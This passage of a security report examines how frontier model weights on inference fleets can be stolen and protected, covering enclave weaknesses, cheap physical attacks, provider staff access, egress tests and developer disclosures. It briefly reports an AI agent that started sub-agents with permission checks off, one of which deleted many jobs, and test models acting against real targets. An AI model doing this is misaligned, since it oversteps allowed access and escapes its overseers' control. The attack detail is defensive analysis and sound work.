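Blackwell meets some of these requirements, such as encrypted links between accelerators. But Thiergart and colleagues point out that its memory isolation and its checks on code depend on the processor's enclave. A flaw in Intel's or AMD's enclave could therefore expose weights on Nvidia's accelerator, even if the accelerator has no flaw. The company running the fleet has to keep up with security updates from both Nvidia and the processor's maker, because a flaw in either one's product could expose the weights.

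They also criticise the lack of any defence against composition attacks. These attacks combine authorised operations, and they threaten a list of approved commands too. An attacker on the host who can choose the accelerator's inputs and the order of its operations may gradually learn the weights from the results. Signing each program doesn't prevent this, because every program in the sequence is legitimate.

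The same objection applies to Anthropic's loader design, because the untrusted part of the serving software chooses which signed programs to run and when. Reviewers would therefore have to examine what the programs can do together, which is much more work than approving them one at a time. An image like Nvidia's is less exposed because the software that chooses the order is inside the enclave, but a break-in through a customer's request would remove that advantage.

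The draft mentions two possible solutions. In Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, the accelerator's firmware checks that operations run in an approved order, without requiring trust in the processor. Alternatively, a developer can merge many small operations into a few large programs, called fused kernels, and verify that they leak no data, alone or in combination. This needs no help from a chip maker, but it may complicate the developer's software. Merging might also recover speed, since confidential mode adds overhead to every instruction the host sends.

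Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. They want AI companies to press chip makers for the needed features while new chips are still being designed, because hardware features take years to develop. Until such chips are available, a developer can use enclaves to strengthen an SL3 or SL4 fleet but cannot claim that its accelerators meet the draft's requirements.

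### The people who remain

At the example company, 68 people could reach the weights, not counting the administrators of its login, storage, signing and key systems. Suppose again that there are six of these administrators. Suppose also that four of the 12 release engineers build and sign the enclave's image, while the other eight can only deploy images already on the approved list. If every host has an enclave and two people must approve each image and each policy change, access is as follows.

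| Group | People | Can they still obtain the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint group | 8 | Yes, from training storage |
| Administrators of the login, storage, signing and key systems | 6 | Yes, with a second person's approval |
| Release engineers who build and sign the enclave's image | 4 | Yes, with a second person's approval |
| Other release engineers | 8 | No, unless they find a flaw in the enclave |
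| Other on-call engineers | 48 | No, unless they find a flaw in the enclave |

Eighteen people can still copy the weights, which is within RAND's limit of 20. The split between hosts and the systems that control them had already cut the number to 26. If an attacker takes over 1% of accounts a year, as assumed earlier, the chance of a theft falls only from about 9% to about 8%, because the checkpoint group can still act alone. If the company also requires two approvals for access to checkpoints, the drop is from about 3% to about 1.4%.

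The calculation understates what an enclave adds. The split keeps on-call engineers away from the weights only while nobody has root on a serving host, whether through a forgotten login, an operating system flaw or a misused emergency account. With an enclave, root alone doesn't expose the weights. On-call engineers could repair the host's operating system while the weights stay loaded, which would shorten repairs that used to require clearing the host. They should still request access for each repair, because someone with root controls everything that enters and leaves the enclave and is well placed to look for a flaw in it.

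The six administrators and the four image engineers belong in the top tier, with the deepest vetting and the closest monitoring. No one should be in both groups, and each new image should need approval from both. The key service also needs people on call, and Google's figure of 14 people for a healthy rota is more than the two groups combined. Ordinary on-call engineers can fill the rota if they are allowed only to restart the service, not to change its software, policy or list of approved images.

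## The compute provider's staff and physical access to hosts

The 18 people who can still copy the weights at the example company are all its employees. If the company rents its 2,000 hosts, the compute provider's staff also work on those machines, and the company does not hire, vet or count them. Chip makers developed confidential virtual machines so that cloud customers would not have to trust the people who run the cloud. Confidential virtual machines protect against commands sent to the host, but much less well against someone who can open its case.

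### Whose machines serve the leading models

Anthropic offers Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms as well as its own interface. In 2023, OpenAI named Microsoft as the only other company with its weights. In October 2025, it made deals to add Broadcom and AMD hardware to its Nvidia machines from 2026. Google serves Gemini mostly from data centres it runs itself. Developers do not publish full lists of sites, and a model's availability on a cloud platform is not enough to establish whose employees look after the hosts.

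Some of the sites may be abroad. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promotes exports of complete AI systems, and the newsletter writer elsiejang1, in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, expects that US cloud firms will manage chips and data centres in partner countries as a result. Technicians at such a site would live under another government's laws, and that government could press them to cooperate.

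Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish between a provider renting out virtual machines, accelerators, storage and a key service, on which the developer builds its own inference service, and a provider running the inference service itself. Amazon does the latter with Bedrock, Google with Vertex AI and Microsoft with Azure's AI services. If the provider's engineers also maintain the program that loads the weights, they belong in the inventory with the developer's release engineers.

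### What the provider's staff can do by default

Without confidential computing, the company that supplies the servers and the hypervisor can read anything in a host's memory. Cohere's *Security Model* acknowledges this about the machines its own service runs on. Few of the provider's employees need that access, but several groups have some of it. The table assumes that the provider places no special restrictions on its staff.

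| Role at the provider | Ordinary rented host | Host with a hardware enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Administrators of the hypervisor and host firmware | Can read the memory that holds the weights | Cannot, unless they find a flaw in the enclave |
| Support and control-plane staff | Can stop, duplicate or reconfigure the developer's machines | The same, but a duplicate gets no decryption key without a valid attestation |
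| Administrators of the provider's key service, if the developer uses it | Can decrypt a copy from storage | The same, because they do not need an enclave |
| Hardware technicians | Can remove drives and attach devices | Can take only encrypted weights from the drives, but can attach devices that defeat the enclave |

The key service is the easiest of these to overlook. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that the provider has physical and network access to it and could bypass a policy that releases the key only to an enclave.

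Enclaves also leave the provider in control of whether the service runs. In Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model*, the machines' operator can still switch them off, block their network or refuse to start the virtual machine. These actions cause an outage rather than a theft of the weights, but a developer under pressure from an outage may be tempted to use its emergency accounts.

### What the providers promise

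Amazon makes the strongest promise. It says its Nitro System, the hardware and hypervisor beneath its virtual machines, gives its own operators no way to reach customers' data, and that no administrator account can override this, even for maintenance. Amazon also includes the guarantee in its service terms, so a customer could enforce it in court. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite Nitro as their example of restricted operator access, and note that outsiders usually find such claims hard to check. But NCC Group, a security consultancy, reviewed Amazon's claims in 2023 and reported no gaps that would undermine them and no sign that an Amazon employee could gain access to customers' data on any host.

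The review is useful evidence, but it is three years old and covers the system's interfaces and Amazon's claims about them, not employees who work on the hardware itself. Nitro also does not restrict the developer's own staff. On an ordinary Nitro virtual machine, the example company's 60 on-call engineers would still have root. To shut them out, the company would need Nitro Enclaves, a separate feature that isolates part of a virtual machine from its administrators.

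A developer that distrusts Amazon also cannot get independent attestation from Nitro, because Amazon designs the hardware and Nitro's own hypervisor signs the attestations. Google's Confidential VMs and Microsoft's Azure Confidential VMs generally rest on Intel's and AMD's protections, so a company other than the provider certifies the hardware, but Google and Microsoft inherit any flaws in those chips. Google adds Confidential Space, a service that runs only a signed program inside such a machine, and has published its own security overview. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that the three providers' products make "some of the guarantees" a confidential service needs, but they mention a ban on operator access and an outside review of it only for Amazon.

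Cohere designed its encrypted service to keep out privileged insiders at both the cloud provider and Cohere itself. It promises this protection for customers' prompts and answers, not for model weights, though the same memory protections would apply to both. Cohere lists "deep physical access" among the remaining risks, with examples such as measuring a chip's power use or probing its interior. These examples suggest attacks that require a specialist laboratory, but the attacks researchers have published since 2025 need far less.

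### Cheap physical attacks on enclaves

In September 2025, researchers from Belgium and Britain announced Battering RAM, an attack that defeats both Intel's and AMD's enclaves using a small circuit board inside the server. The board costs less than €50. KU Leuven, the Belgian university involved, warned that the attack leaves no trace and that an attacker might get the necessary access through data-centre maintenance staff or government surveillance. The same team's earlier attack, BadRAM, used $10 of equipment against AMD's enclaves, according to the trade publication SecurityWeek. Intel and AMD responded to BadRAM with software fixes.

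Three more physical attacks followed within a year. Some of the researchers who later produced TEE.fail created WireTap at Georgia Tech and Purdue University. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of equipment for WireTap and Battering RAM at between $50 and $1,000. Both work only against DDR4 server memory, while TEE.fail works against its successor, DDR5, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*. DDRop, from September 2026, also works against DDR5. The table also lists Mior, an attack published the same month that needs no physical access.

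| Attack | Year | Access needed | Equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | 2025 | The server's motherboard | Under €50 | Power to read and change memory in SGX, Intel's older kind of enclave, which protects one program. Also broke AMD's enclaves |
| WireTap | 2025 | The server's hardware | Up to $1,000 | The keys that sign SGX attestations |
| TEE.fail | 2025 | The server's hardware, for about three minutes, and control of its operating system | Under $1,000 | The keys that sign Intel's attestations, and secret keys from inside an AMD confidential virtual machine |
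| DDRop | 2026 | The server's hardware, briefly, and control of its software | Under $200 | Full control of an Intel confidential virtual machine, and forged attestations. Less on AMD |
| Mior | 2026 | Control of the host's software only | None | Power to read and change the memory of AMD confidential virtual machines, and forged attestations |

Earlier work had put the cost of equipment for observing a server's memory traffic at around $170,000, but *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a version built from second-hand parts that hobbyists could afford. The three-minute figure comes from Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). If that speed holds outside a laboratory, the procedure fits easily into a normal repair. TEE.fail's equipment was bulky and slowed the server's memory, which a monitoring program might have noticed. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester,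 Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a compact board that takes minutes to install and runs at full speed, which removes that warning sign.

No software update can remove the underlying weakness. Intel's first enclaves, on personal computers, protected at most 512 megabytes of memory and checked that nobody had altered its contents or restored old ones. To protect a terabyte on servers, the chip makers dropped those checks and used a simpler form of encryption. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it cannot change the encryption in existing processors, and they therefore expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. A developer with a one-terabyte model cannot use the older, safer enclaves because they are too small.

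### What forged attestations mean for a fleet

None of these teams extracted a model's weights from an accelerator. In confidential mode, the accelerator keeps its copy of the weights in its own memory, which they did not attack. Key release is the greater danger, because someone who can forge an attestation can use an unprotected machine to request the key and read the weights there.

Chuang and colleagues demonstrated most of this chain on other people's software. They ran a language-model service with no enclave, and it still passed Nvidia's attestation checks. They also presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as if it came from their own. This weakens the defence of demanding valid attestations from both the processor and the accelerator, which the example company might have relied on. Separate attestations help only if the key service can verify that both chips are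 in the same machine.

Mior can be used by a different group of people, those who control only the host's software. AMD built its enclaves to withstand a hostile hypervisor, so such an attack defeats a protection the product was designed to provide. For the example company, this group may include the provider's hypervisor administrators and any on-call engineer who has root during a repair. The 48 engineers who could no longer reach the weights "unless they find a flaw in the enclave" could have used this one if they had known of it. XCA's *Mior* (2026) concerns only AMD's processors. A company that had tested its most sensitive model on both Intel and AMD hosts could move it from one to the other after such a discovery.

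### The chip makers' replies

Intel and AMD do not dispute the results of the physical attacks, but they say such attacks fall outside what their enclaves are meant to stop. In response to Battering RAM and WireTap, Intel said it had stated this limit in 2021 and would not register the findings as a vulnerability. It recommended an optional integrity check on its newer server processors, which gives some protection against attacks like Battering RAM. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no mitigations for TEE.fail. Both companies said DDRop was also out of scope, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

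Similarly, Nvidia's threat model covers anyone with privileged access at the data centre who uses the platform's normal controls, but excludes physical attacks and side channels (leaks through signals such as timing).

The chip makers' position is reasonable for a company that runs its own building. For a tenant it is circular. A tenant buys an enclave to avoid trusting the provider, and the enclave is safe only if the provider keeps attackers away from the hardware. A poster on TEE.fail sums up the advice: "Users of TEEs must ensure they trust their cloud." (TEE is the abbreviation for a trusted execution environment, another name for a hardware enclave.)

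The exclusion also affects a company's security level. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's summary of RAND's 2024 recommendations, enclaves at SL4 and SL5 must include protection against physical attacks. Intel and AMD say their current enclaves do not, so on rented hosts the building has to supply that protection. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, has the more modest aim of making attacks by the machine's operator economically unattractive. But a $200 board is a trivial expense for someone stealing a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train, so any remaining deterrence comes from guards, cameras, locked cages and the risk of prison.

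### Rules for a host that a technician opens

TEE.fail and DDRop require control of the server's software as well as its hardware, so the developer can defend against them by keeping the two kinds of access separate. It can insist that the provider's technicians have no accounts on the hosts, and refuse any engineer a root session on a host during a hardware repair. A theft would then take two people, probably from two companies. This protection is weaker where the provider runs the hypervisor, because one senior manager there could direct both the technicians and the administrators.

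The company can also restrict which machines may have the key. Intel notes that owners can show which machines they control by listing the certificates that the processors present during attestation, and Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain services are introducing lists of approved processors or checks of a machine's location. The example company would record its 2,000 processors when the hosts arrive, and the key service would refuse the key to any others. This would block attestations forged with keys from an unlisted machine, but not those forged with keys from a listed host, so the company has to know when anyone opens a listed host.

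If one host a day needs a technician, technicians open hosts 365 times a year. A second person could spend ten minutes after each repair comparing the inside of the machine with a photograph of an untouched one. This would take about 61 hours a year, which is very little work for a fleet of this size. An inspection by the technician's own colleague provides less assurance than one by the developer's employee, who may have to travel. Random inspections are a poor substitute because a developer that looks inside 100 of the 2,000 hosts each year has a 5% chance of finding a device in any particular one.

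A thief would not report opening a server, so the developer needs another way to detect it. Technicians normally switch a server off to work on its memory, and the fleet's monitoring program records every host that stops responding. Each of these outages should match a repair order. If an outage has no explanation, the key service should drop that host from its list until someone has looked inside. The same inspection makes sense for new hardware, because Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker may tamper with it before delivery. Contracts should require the provider to destroy failed drives on site or return them, and to give the developer a list of everyone with keys to its racks.

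These rules would make it hard for one technician to carry out a quick, quiet attack, but they would do little against a provider whose management or government wanted the weights.

### The dispute over Anthropic's commitment

A long online argument about Anthropic concerned whether a developer has to stop a provider of that kind. The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force in 2025 committed it to being highly protected against most attackers' attempts to steal the weights of models under its ASL-3 rules. Anthropic excluded a few kinds of attacker, including "sophisticated insiders", whom it defined as insiders who have "persistent access or can request time-limited access to systems that ...".

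The post that inferred the spread of Claude's weights from its cloud regions also argued that Anthropic was probably breaking this commitment. In the critics' scenario, a senior executive at Amazon, Google or Microsoft decides to obtain Claude and sends people to an inference host to extract the weights while they are decrypted. The critics argued that no developer can keep out those who control the building, and that any security professional would agree. One critic offered two-to-one odds that an independent expert would not find Anthropic robust to this threat. The critics also cited Anthropic's paper with Pattern Labs, which describes protections that ordinary data centres lack.

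Much of the argument was about the meaning of "access". If it includes anyone who can walk up to a host or log in to it, the provider's executives and technicians are sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic never promised to stop. Anthropic has then kept its commitment, but the commitment excludes perhaps hundreds of people outside the company whose interests differ from Anthropic's. If it means authorised access to the weights, as one participant who defended the company had understood it, almost all of the provider's staff are among the attackers Anthropic promised to withstand. That participant believed that Anthropic did withstand them, but said that the judgement was someone else's to make and that they did not know every detail of how the company had checked its partners. The critics replied that authorisation is a strange way to classify people who might steal the weights.

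Other defenders argued that physical access to a server is different from access to what runs on it, and that a well-run provider prevents any single employee from overriding its controls. They pointed to Nitro, to NCC Group's review, and to the top-secret systems that the same companies run for the American government. They added that a developer with no technical means of excluding its provider can still reduce the risk with contracts, audits and several layers of control, and they asked the critics to describe a specific attack and explain why those measures would fail. One critic answered that Claude runs mostly in ordinary commercial data centres, which lack the protections of the government ones.

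Research published since then has strengthened the critics' technical claim. TEE.fail and DDRop are specific attacks with known costs, and the chip makers agree that preventing them depends on the data center's physical security. The defenders still have a good point that an attack shown in a laboratory is harder to carry out in a guarded data center. Neither attack has extracted a frontier model's weights, both require control of the server's software, and neither result covers Nitro or Google's accelerators. Contracts and audits probably deter a provider as a company, since it would risk a partnership worth billions of dollars. They do much less to deter an employee secretly working for a foreign state, which is the kind of attacker RAND expects at SL4.

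Anthropic's account supports a middle position. In its 2025 plan for a loader, Anthropic knowingly trusted compute providers with the hypervisor and the building, the two things the critics worry about. Outsiders cannot tell whether that trust was justified because the contracts, the access records and the results of tests of the providers' physical security are not public.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, but its risk report of that month kept the exclusion and almost the same definition. Read literally, the definition covers a technician who can request entry to a hall of inference hosts. Anthropic could settle this part of the dispute with one sentence saying whether the definition includes the provider's staff.

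### RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes a strategy for purpose-built facilities that would protect trained models against the most capable states, a level of security called SL5. In 2024 RAND judged that level out of reach, but it now says organisations can build these centres with proven technology.

The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and connects them with data diodes, hardware links that carry data in one direction only. This prevents weights from leaving over the link for incoming requests and commands from entering over the link for outgoing answers. RAND wants formal verification of the rules for exchanging data between the parts, which means a mathematical proof that the design behaves as specified. Such proofs are practical only for small, simple components, which is one reason RAND keeps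 features to a minimum and plans the system as a whole, from the concept down to the circuits.

Weights could still leave slowly through the link that carries the answers, so the facility would need an egress limit too. With only a few users, that limit could be as strict as one for a company's internal use.

RAND names three operational constraints that limit the design's general use: limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. It recommends the centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The costs in the table are judgements about how the constraints would affect the example company.

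| Constraint | What it protects against | Cost for a public service |
|---|---|---|
| Limited connectivity | Remote break-ins, and theft over the network | Customers could not connect freely, and agents could not browse the web |
| Fixed software | Malicious or faulty updates | A new release every two weeks would be impossible, and known faults would last longer |
| Restricted physical access | Technicians who attach devices, and executives who order them to | Broken hosts would stay broken until the next permitted visit |

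Restricted entry may be the cheapest of the three. If one host a day needs a technician and technicians may enter only once a quarter, about 91 of the 2,000 hosts are out of service by the end of each quarter. The company could cover that with 5% more machines. Restricting entry would also replace the 365 openings a year with four supervised visits.

Keeping software unchanged is much harder for a company that competes on its latest model. It also conflicts with ordinary security practice, since RAND's SL3 rules call for critical updates within seven days. RAND appears to reason that small, verified components have fewer flaws and that an isolated building gives attackers fewer ways to reach them. That trade-off is plausible for a model that changes once or twice a year, but not for a service that may need several rounds of fixes within weeks, as Anthropic's did in 2025.

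RAND also recommends that interested organisations begin detailed design and prototypes, which suggests that a working centre is some way off. Meanwhile, companies are rapidly building ordinary data centres. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, warns that these are not on track to be secure against advanced states.

A developer that rents most of its fleet could still use one such centre to serve a single model that it considers too dangerous for rented hosts to a small number of approved customers. The centre would need its own staff, though fewer than a commercial data centre. The developer could vet each of them, but only if its contract with the builder settles which company employs them.

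## Testing the controls and what developers have disclosed

Numbers like the 68 people who could reach the example company's weights are also useful for judging a real fleet. A reviewer, such as an auditor, regulator or large customer, can ask a developer for five such numbers and test whether they are true. The values in the table come from the earlier calculations for the example company. The boundary between good and bad values is a judgement, because AI data centres have no established standard for it.

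| Measure | Good value | Bad value |
|---|---|---|
| People and software accounts with effective access to plaintext weights | 18 people and a short list of software accounts | 68 people, or just the names on the storage access list |
| Privileged sessions per thousand hosts a month | 1.5 | 152 |
| Break-glass uses reviewed within seven days | All of them | Fewer than all, or no recorded uses in a year |
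| Approved enclave images older than the last security fix | None, a week after a critical fix | 25 of 26 |
| Time to move a full copy past the egress limits | About two weeks | 1.6 hours |

### How a developer can flatter each number

A developer could lower its access count without removing anyone's access by entering a group of engineers as one account, listing a service account without the people who can act as it, leaving out the provider's staff, or counting at an hour when nobody holds a temporary grant. Servers have a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer through which administrators restart and repair the machine remotely. Guo and Tomlinson point out that it runs independently of the operating system and can change firmware and the way the machine starts. Its administrators therefore belong in the count unless an enclave keeps them from reaching the weights.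 A reviewer can check the count by picking one host at random, working backwards from its memory to everyone who controls it, and comparing the names with the developer's list.

A company can report few privileged sessions and still have a lot of access if each session is long or covers many machines. One eight-hour session on 100 hosts gives 800 host-hours of access, while the example company's 37 sessions a year, each 20 minutes on one host, give about 12. The reviewer should also ask for host-hours and read the list of approved commands, because a command that accepts any text is effectively a shell, and the company won't count its use as a session.

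Reviewers of emergency access can reach a 100% review rate by approving every session unread. The security team can stage a suspicious emergency session once a quarter, without warning the reviewers, and see whether they question it. A year with no recorded uses is also a bad sign. Google's engineers recommend testing emergency access regularly, so an empty log means staff are either not testing it or not logging the tests.

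The image count depends on what the company calls a security fix and the date it starts counting from. It also leaves out hosts still running an image that has been removed from the approved list. The company should report both the old images on the list and the hosts still running any old image.

The time to move a copy out depends heavily on the assumptions. The example company could truthfully report 1.6 years for a one-terabyte copy leaving one host, or 1.6 hours for the smallest copy leaving all 2,000 hosts at once. The two weeks in the table also assume that the company reruns a sample of its answers to check them, and that this check works as well as it did in the 2025 research. A reviewer should insist on an estimate that assumes the smallest useful copy and counts all the hosts and every route out, including logs and transfers between regions.

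These numbers exclude events that nobody logged. Anthropic disclosed two examples in its August 2026 risk report, according to a security blogger's commentary, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's data-labelling contractors used its models without the filters that block biological-weapons content. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught, so there were no flags to review. In the other case, an employee whose AI use Anthropic didn't log gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Staff learned about the agents only because the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent that deleted them meant to delete only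 its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

A reviewer can test for such gaps by asking an engineer to do something harmless that the monthly total should include, such as opening an approved session on a cleared host. If the total doesn't rise by one, it is unreliable.

### An exercise that starts from one on-call account

Counting the people with authorised access shows who is supposed to be able to reach the weights, but others may be able to as well. To check, a company can authorise testers to try to obtain a decoy copy of the weights using only the access rights of one on-call engineer.

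The decoy is a file of random numbers with the size, layout and naming of a real serving copy, so no real weights move if the testers succeed. The company stores it in a regional bucket under the same access rules as the real copy, gives it its own decryption key, and loads it on a few otherwise ordinary hosts that serve no customers. The head of security approves the exercise in writing, lists the accounts, hosts and hours the testers may use, and names someone who can stop it at any time. The people who watch the alarms should not know the date. If the company rents the hosts, the provider also has to agree.

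The testers record whether they read the decoy, how many other people had to give approval, when the first alarm went off and when someone acted on it. In the example company's original arrangement, one on-call account would reach the decoy without anyone's approval. Under the split, the attempt should be refused. The company can then repeat the exercise with a colleague who approves every request, to see what two dishonest engineers or two stolen accounts could do. It can also run the test using an on-call agent's identity.

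Someone with the proper authority should fetch the decoy before the test. Otherwise, the testers may fail only because it was in the wrong place. Anthropic similarly asks the organisations that test its models for cyber abilities to confirm beforehand that each challenge is solvable. Even a valid failure proves little by itself, since 20 independent attempts would all fail about 5% of the time if each had a one-in-seven chance of success.

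Some developers will want AI models to do the testing, and Anthropic already uses its own to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes, the isolated environments where models run code. Using AI testers near real weights needs extra care. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute ran one challenge 122 times on several models with internet access. In ten of those runs, the models acted against real targets, according to rud.is. Anthropic now wants evaluators to state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as descriptions of the environment, and to run a monitor that can end the test. A company should probably use human testers until it has run the exercise a few times.

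### Trials of the egress limit and of the inventory

A company can test its egress limit using only random data. A host that serves no customers tries to send one gigabyte to a company machine outside the fleet, using each route in turn: the path that carries answers, the logs, the provider's storage service and the link between regions. With a cap of 20 kilobytes a second, the transfer should take almost 14 hours. If the data arrives within seconds, that route has no cap. An on-call engineer acting alone should also try to raise the cap, and the attempt should fail.

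Fleet-wide traffic accounting needs its own test, because a thief could stay under the cap on every host. To keep the smallest copy from leaving within a month, the example company had to notice about 90 kilobytes a second of unexplained traffic. Testers can have 90 hosts each send an extra kilobyte a second for a day, about eight gigabytes in all, and see whether anyone asks where it came from. They should do this on a busy day, when extra traffic is much harder to spot than on a quiet night.

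The search for unlisted copies should start with file size, because few other files run to hundreds of gigabytes and a hash finds only exact copies. It should cover backups, test deployments, memory dumps, retired drives and staff computers. In her conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected this to decline. Guo and Tomlinson also warn of data left in accelerator memory after a task, so the search should include accelerators, and the company should check a sample of hosts before returning them to a provider.

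Someone outside the search team can measure how thorough a search for copies of model weights is by hiding decoys. Suppose the team finds 16 of 20 decoys, along with four real copies that the inventory doesn't list. If real copies are as easy to find as decoys, those four are about 80% of the unlisted copies, and one more probably hasn't been found. The number not yet found is likely to be higher, because people hide decoys in the places they think of, and real copies also end up elsewhere.

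### What developers have published

Anthropic listed ten controls for protecting weights in its February 2026 risk report, including the egress limits and storage restrictions described earlier. A second employee must approve requests for access to weights. Users of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, and operations on sensitive resources fail if they come from outside approved network locations, even with valid credentials. Hardware login keys, approved devices and a list of permitted software protect employees' accounts and computers. The other two controls are network segmentation and central monitoring.

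These measures are sensible, but they don't settle the questions about operators. Logging in again every hour limits how long a stolen login works, but it doesn't reduce the number of engineers who have logins. The list of permitted software covers employees' devices, not inference hosts. It is also unclear whether an engineer with root on a host that has already loaded the weights needs a second person's approval to read them. Anthropic redacted part of its description of the two-person rule.

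The August report has another list of ten controls. According to rud.is, Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of them and did not reveal which six. The redactions are reasonable because the caveats would help a thief find weaknesses, but readers can't tell which controls have known weaknesses. Anthropic also acknowledged in August that it could not yet stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers using unknown flaws, and claimed that no other frontier developer could either. It expects the problem to grow as it adds computing capacity from providers with uneven security.

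Until May 2025, Anthropic's policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. That month, when it first applied ASL-3, Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders in general. Its advice to the industry is stricter than its own practice. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the third version of the policy recommends protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and refers to RAND's SL4.

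In its April 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it had found errors in its processes, including those for security. It did not consider them a significant risk at that model's capability level but thought the same rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. At the end of August, Anthropic reported that it had reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. This is the closest statement to the access count in the table, but Anthropic gave no figure from before or after the reduction. The company had also temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

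The most recent account is Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated on 19 October 2026. The company has built a prototype that runs on its production inference and checks that answers come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic now also signs all its internal token traffic, which has exposed one rare and harmless fault. It aims to prove that nobody has tampered with the answers. Such a check might also help catch weights hidden in the answers, though Anthropic has not claimed this.

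In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had tested prototype environments to measure how much they would reduce productivity, and it planned to put some inference systems in isolated environments soon. It did not specify whether those systems would serve customers, and the prototypes did not include physical security of a matching standard. Because it is building more of its own sites, Anthropic has added goals for the physical security of data centres and for the security of the machines it runs directly. Its target date for broad security improvements is July 2027. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic does not treat the roadmap's goals as hard commitments.

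The OpenAI and Google statements described earlier are older or more general, so a reviewer needs current figures from both before judging whether either is better or worse than Anthropic. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some much further behind. She noted that the levels are not publicly stated anywhere. She also listed as an open question whether a developer could continue inference at all at SL5.

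### What outside reviewers have checked

Outsiders have examined parts of Anthropic's reports, but not the part on weights. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded that the February report did not adequately support its argument that the risk from automated research was very low. The reviewers saw some non-public material. According to rud.is, a METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic has fixed some of them. The independent review that Anthropic planned with METR in August concerns the incidents in which Claude models reached real systems.

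These reviews show that outsiders can find problems the company has missed, which is a good argument for letting them examine the serving fleet. NCC Group's 2023 review examined operators' access, but at Amazon. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes how the company chooses outside reviewers and what access they get. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, may request a review of a risk report but had not done so for the August report, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic has also promised to embed independent evaluators in the company. Evaluators with that access could check the five numbers without publishing them.

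### Gaps in the data-centre standards

Anthropic says it has tried to align its security programme broadly with SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which are general security standards used in many industries. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) found that these and other widely used standards were not designed for AI training. For example, they do not adequately cover access to checkpoints, and they lack a common vocabulary for events such as the theft of weights. Monitoring that works in an ordinary company may not keep up with the traffic between accelerators. A developer can therefore comply with one of these standards while dozens of people still have a route to its weights.

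The foundation recommends treating checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system and the management plane as tier 0. Both recommendations fit the split, but the analysis covers only training sites with a single owner and tenant, and leaves inference for later work. It includes no advice on where the hosts themselves belong.

Guo and Tomlinson do include inference in the July 2026 draft of NIST's SP 800-239, and they find that AI data centres lack established standards. They consider point-in-time audits inadequate for systems that change so often, and want automatic logging at every point where someone or something touches data. By that standard, a developer should calculate the access count continuously rather than once a year. They count AI agents among the insiders, as Thiergart and colleagues do. For some high-security sites they mention gateways with a limited data rate, and they want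 a person to approve each model before it goes into production.

The NIST draft does not sort operators into tiers or limit how many may have root access on an inference host. It also excludes staff, buildings and the supply chain, which NIST plans to cover separately, so it leaves out most of the risks from a provider's technicians. Public comments closed on 25 September 2026, and NIST describes the draft as groundwork for later guidelines, so a reviewer cannot yet certify a fleet against it.

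IAPS proposes developing a standard in phases, from current best practice up to protection against advanced states. It also wants companies to share information about incidents, noting that OpenAI did not notify the authorities after a significant breach in 2023 because it judged the attacker had acted alone. Without such reports, people writing a standard have little evidence of which controls failed.

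### Whether Illinois's audits reach the weights

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers, under a 2026 law, SB 315. California and New York have similar laws, but neither requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois audit requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). It begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

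The audits cover weight security indirectly, through the safety framework that each developer must publish. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the framework must include the developer's practice for securing "unreleased model weights against unauthorized modification or transfer". According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor checks every year whether the developer complies with the law's framework requirements. An auditor should therefore look at how the developer protects its weights.

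It is less certain whether serving copies count as "unreleased". If the word describes weights that the developer has not published, it covers every copy in a commercial fleet. If it describes models that are not yet on sale, it covers the next model's checkpoints but not the copies on the 2,000 hosts that serve the current one. The broader reading seems more natural because the phrase refers to the weights rather than the model, but a developer could argue for the narrower one.

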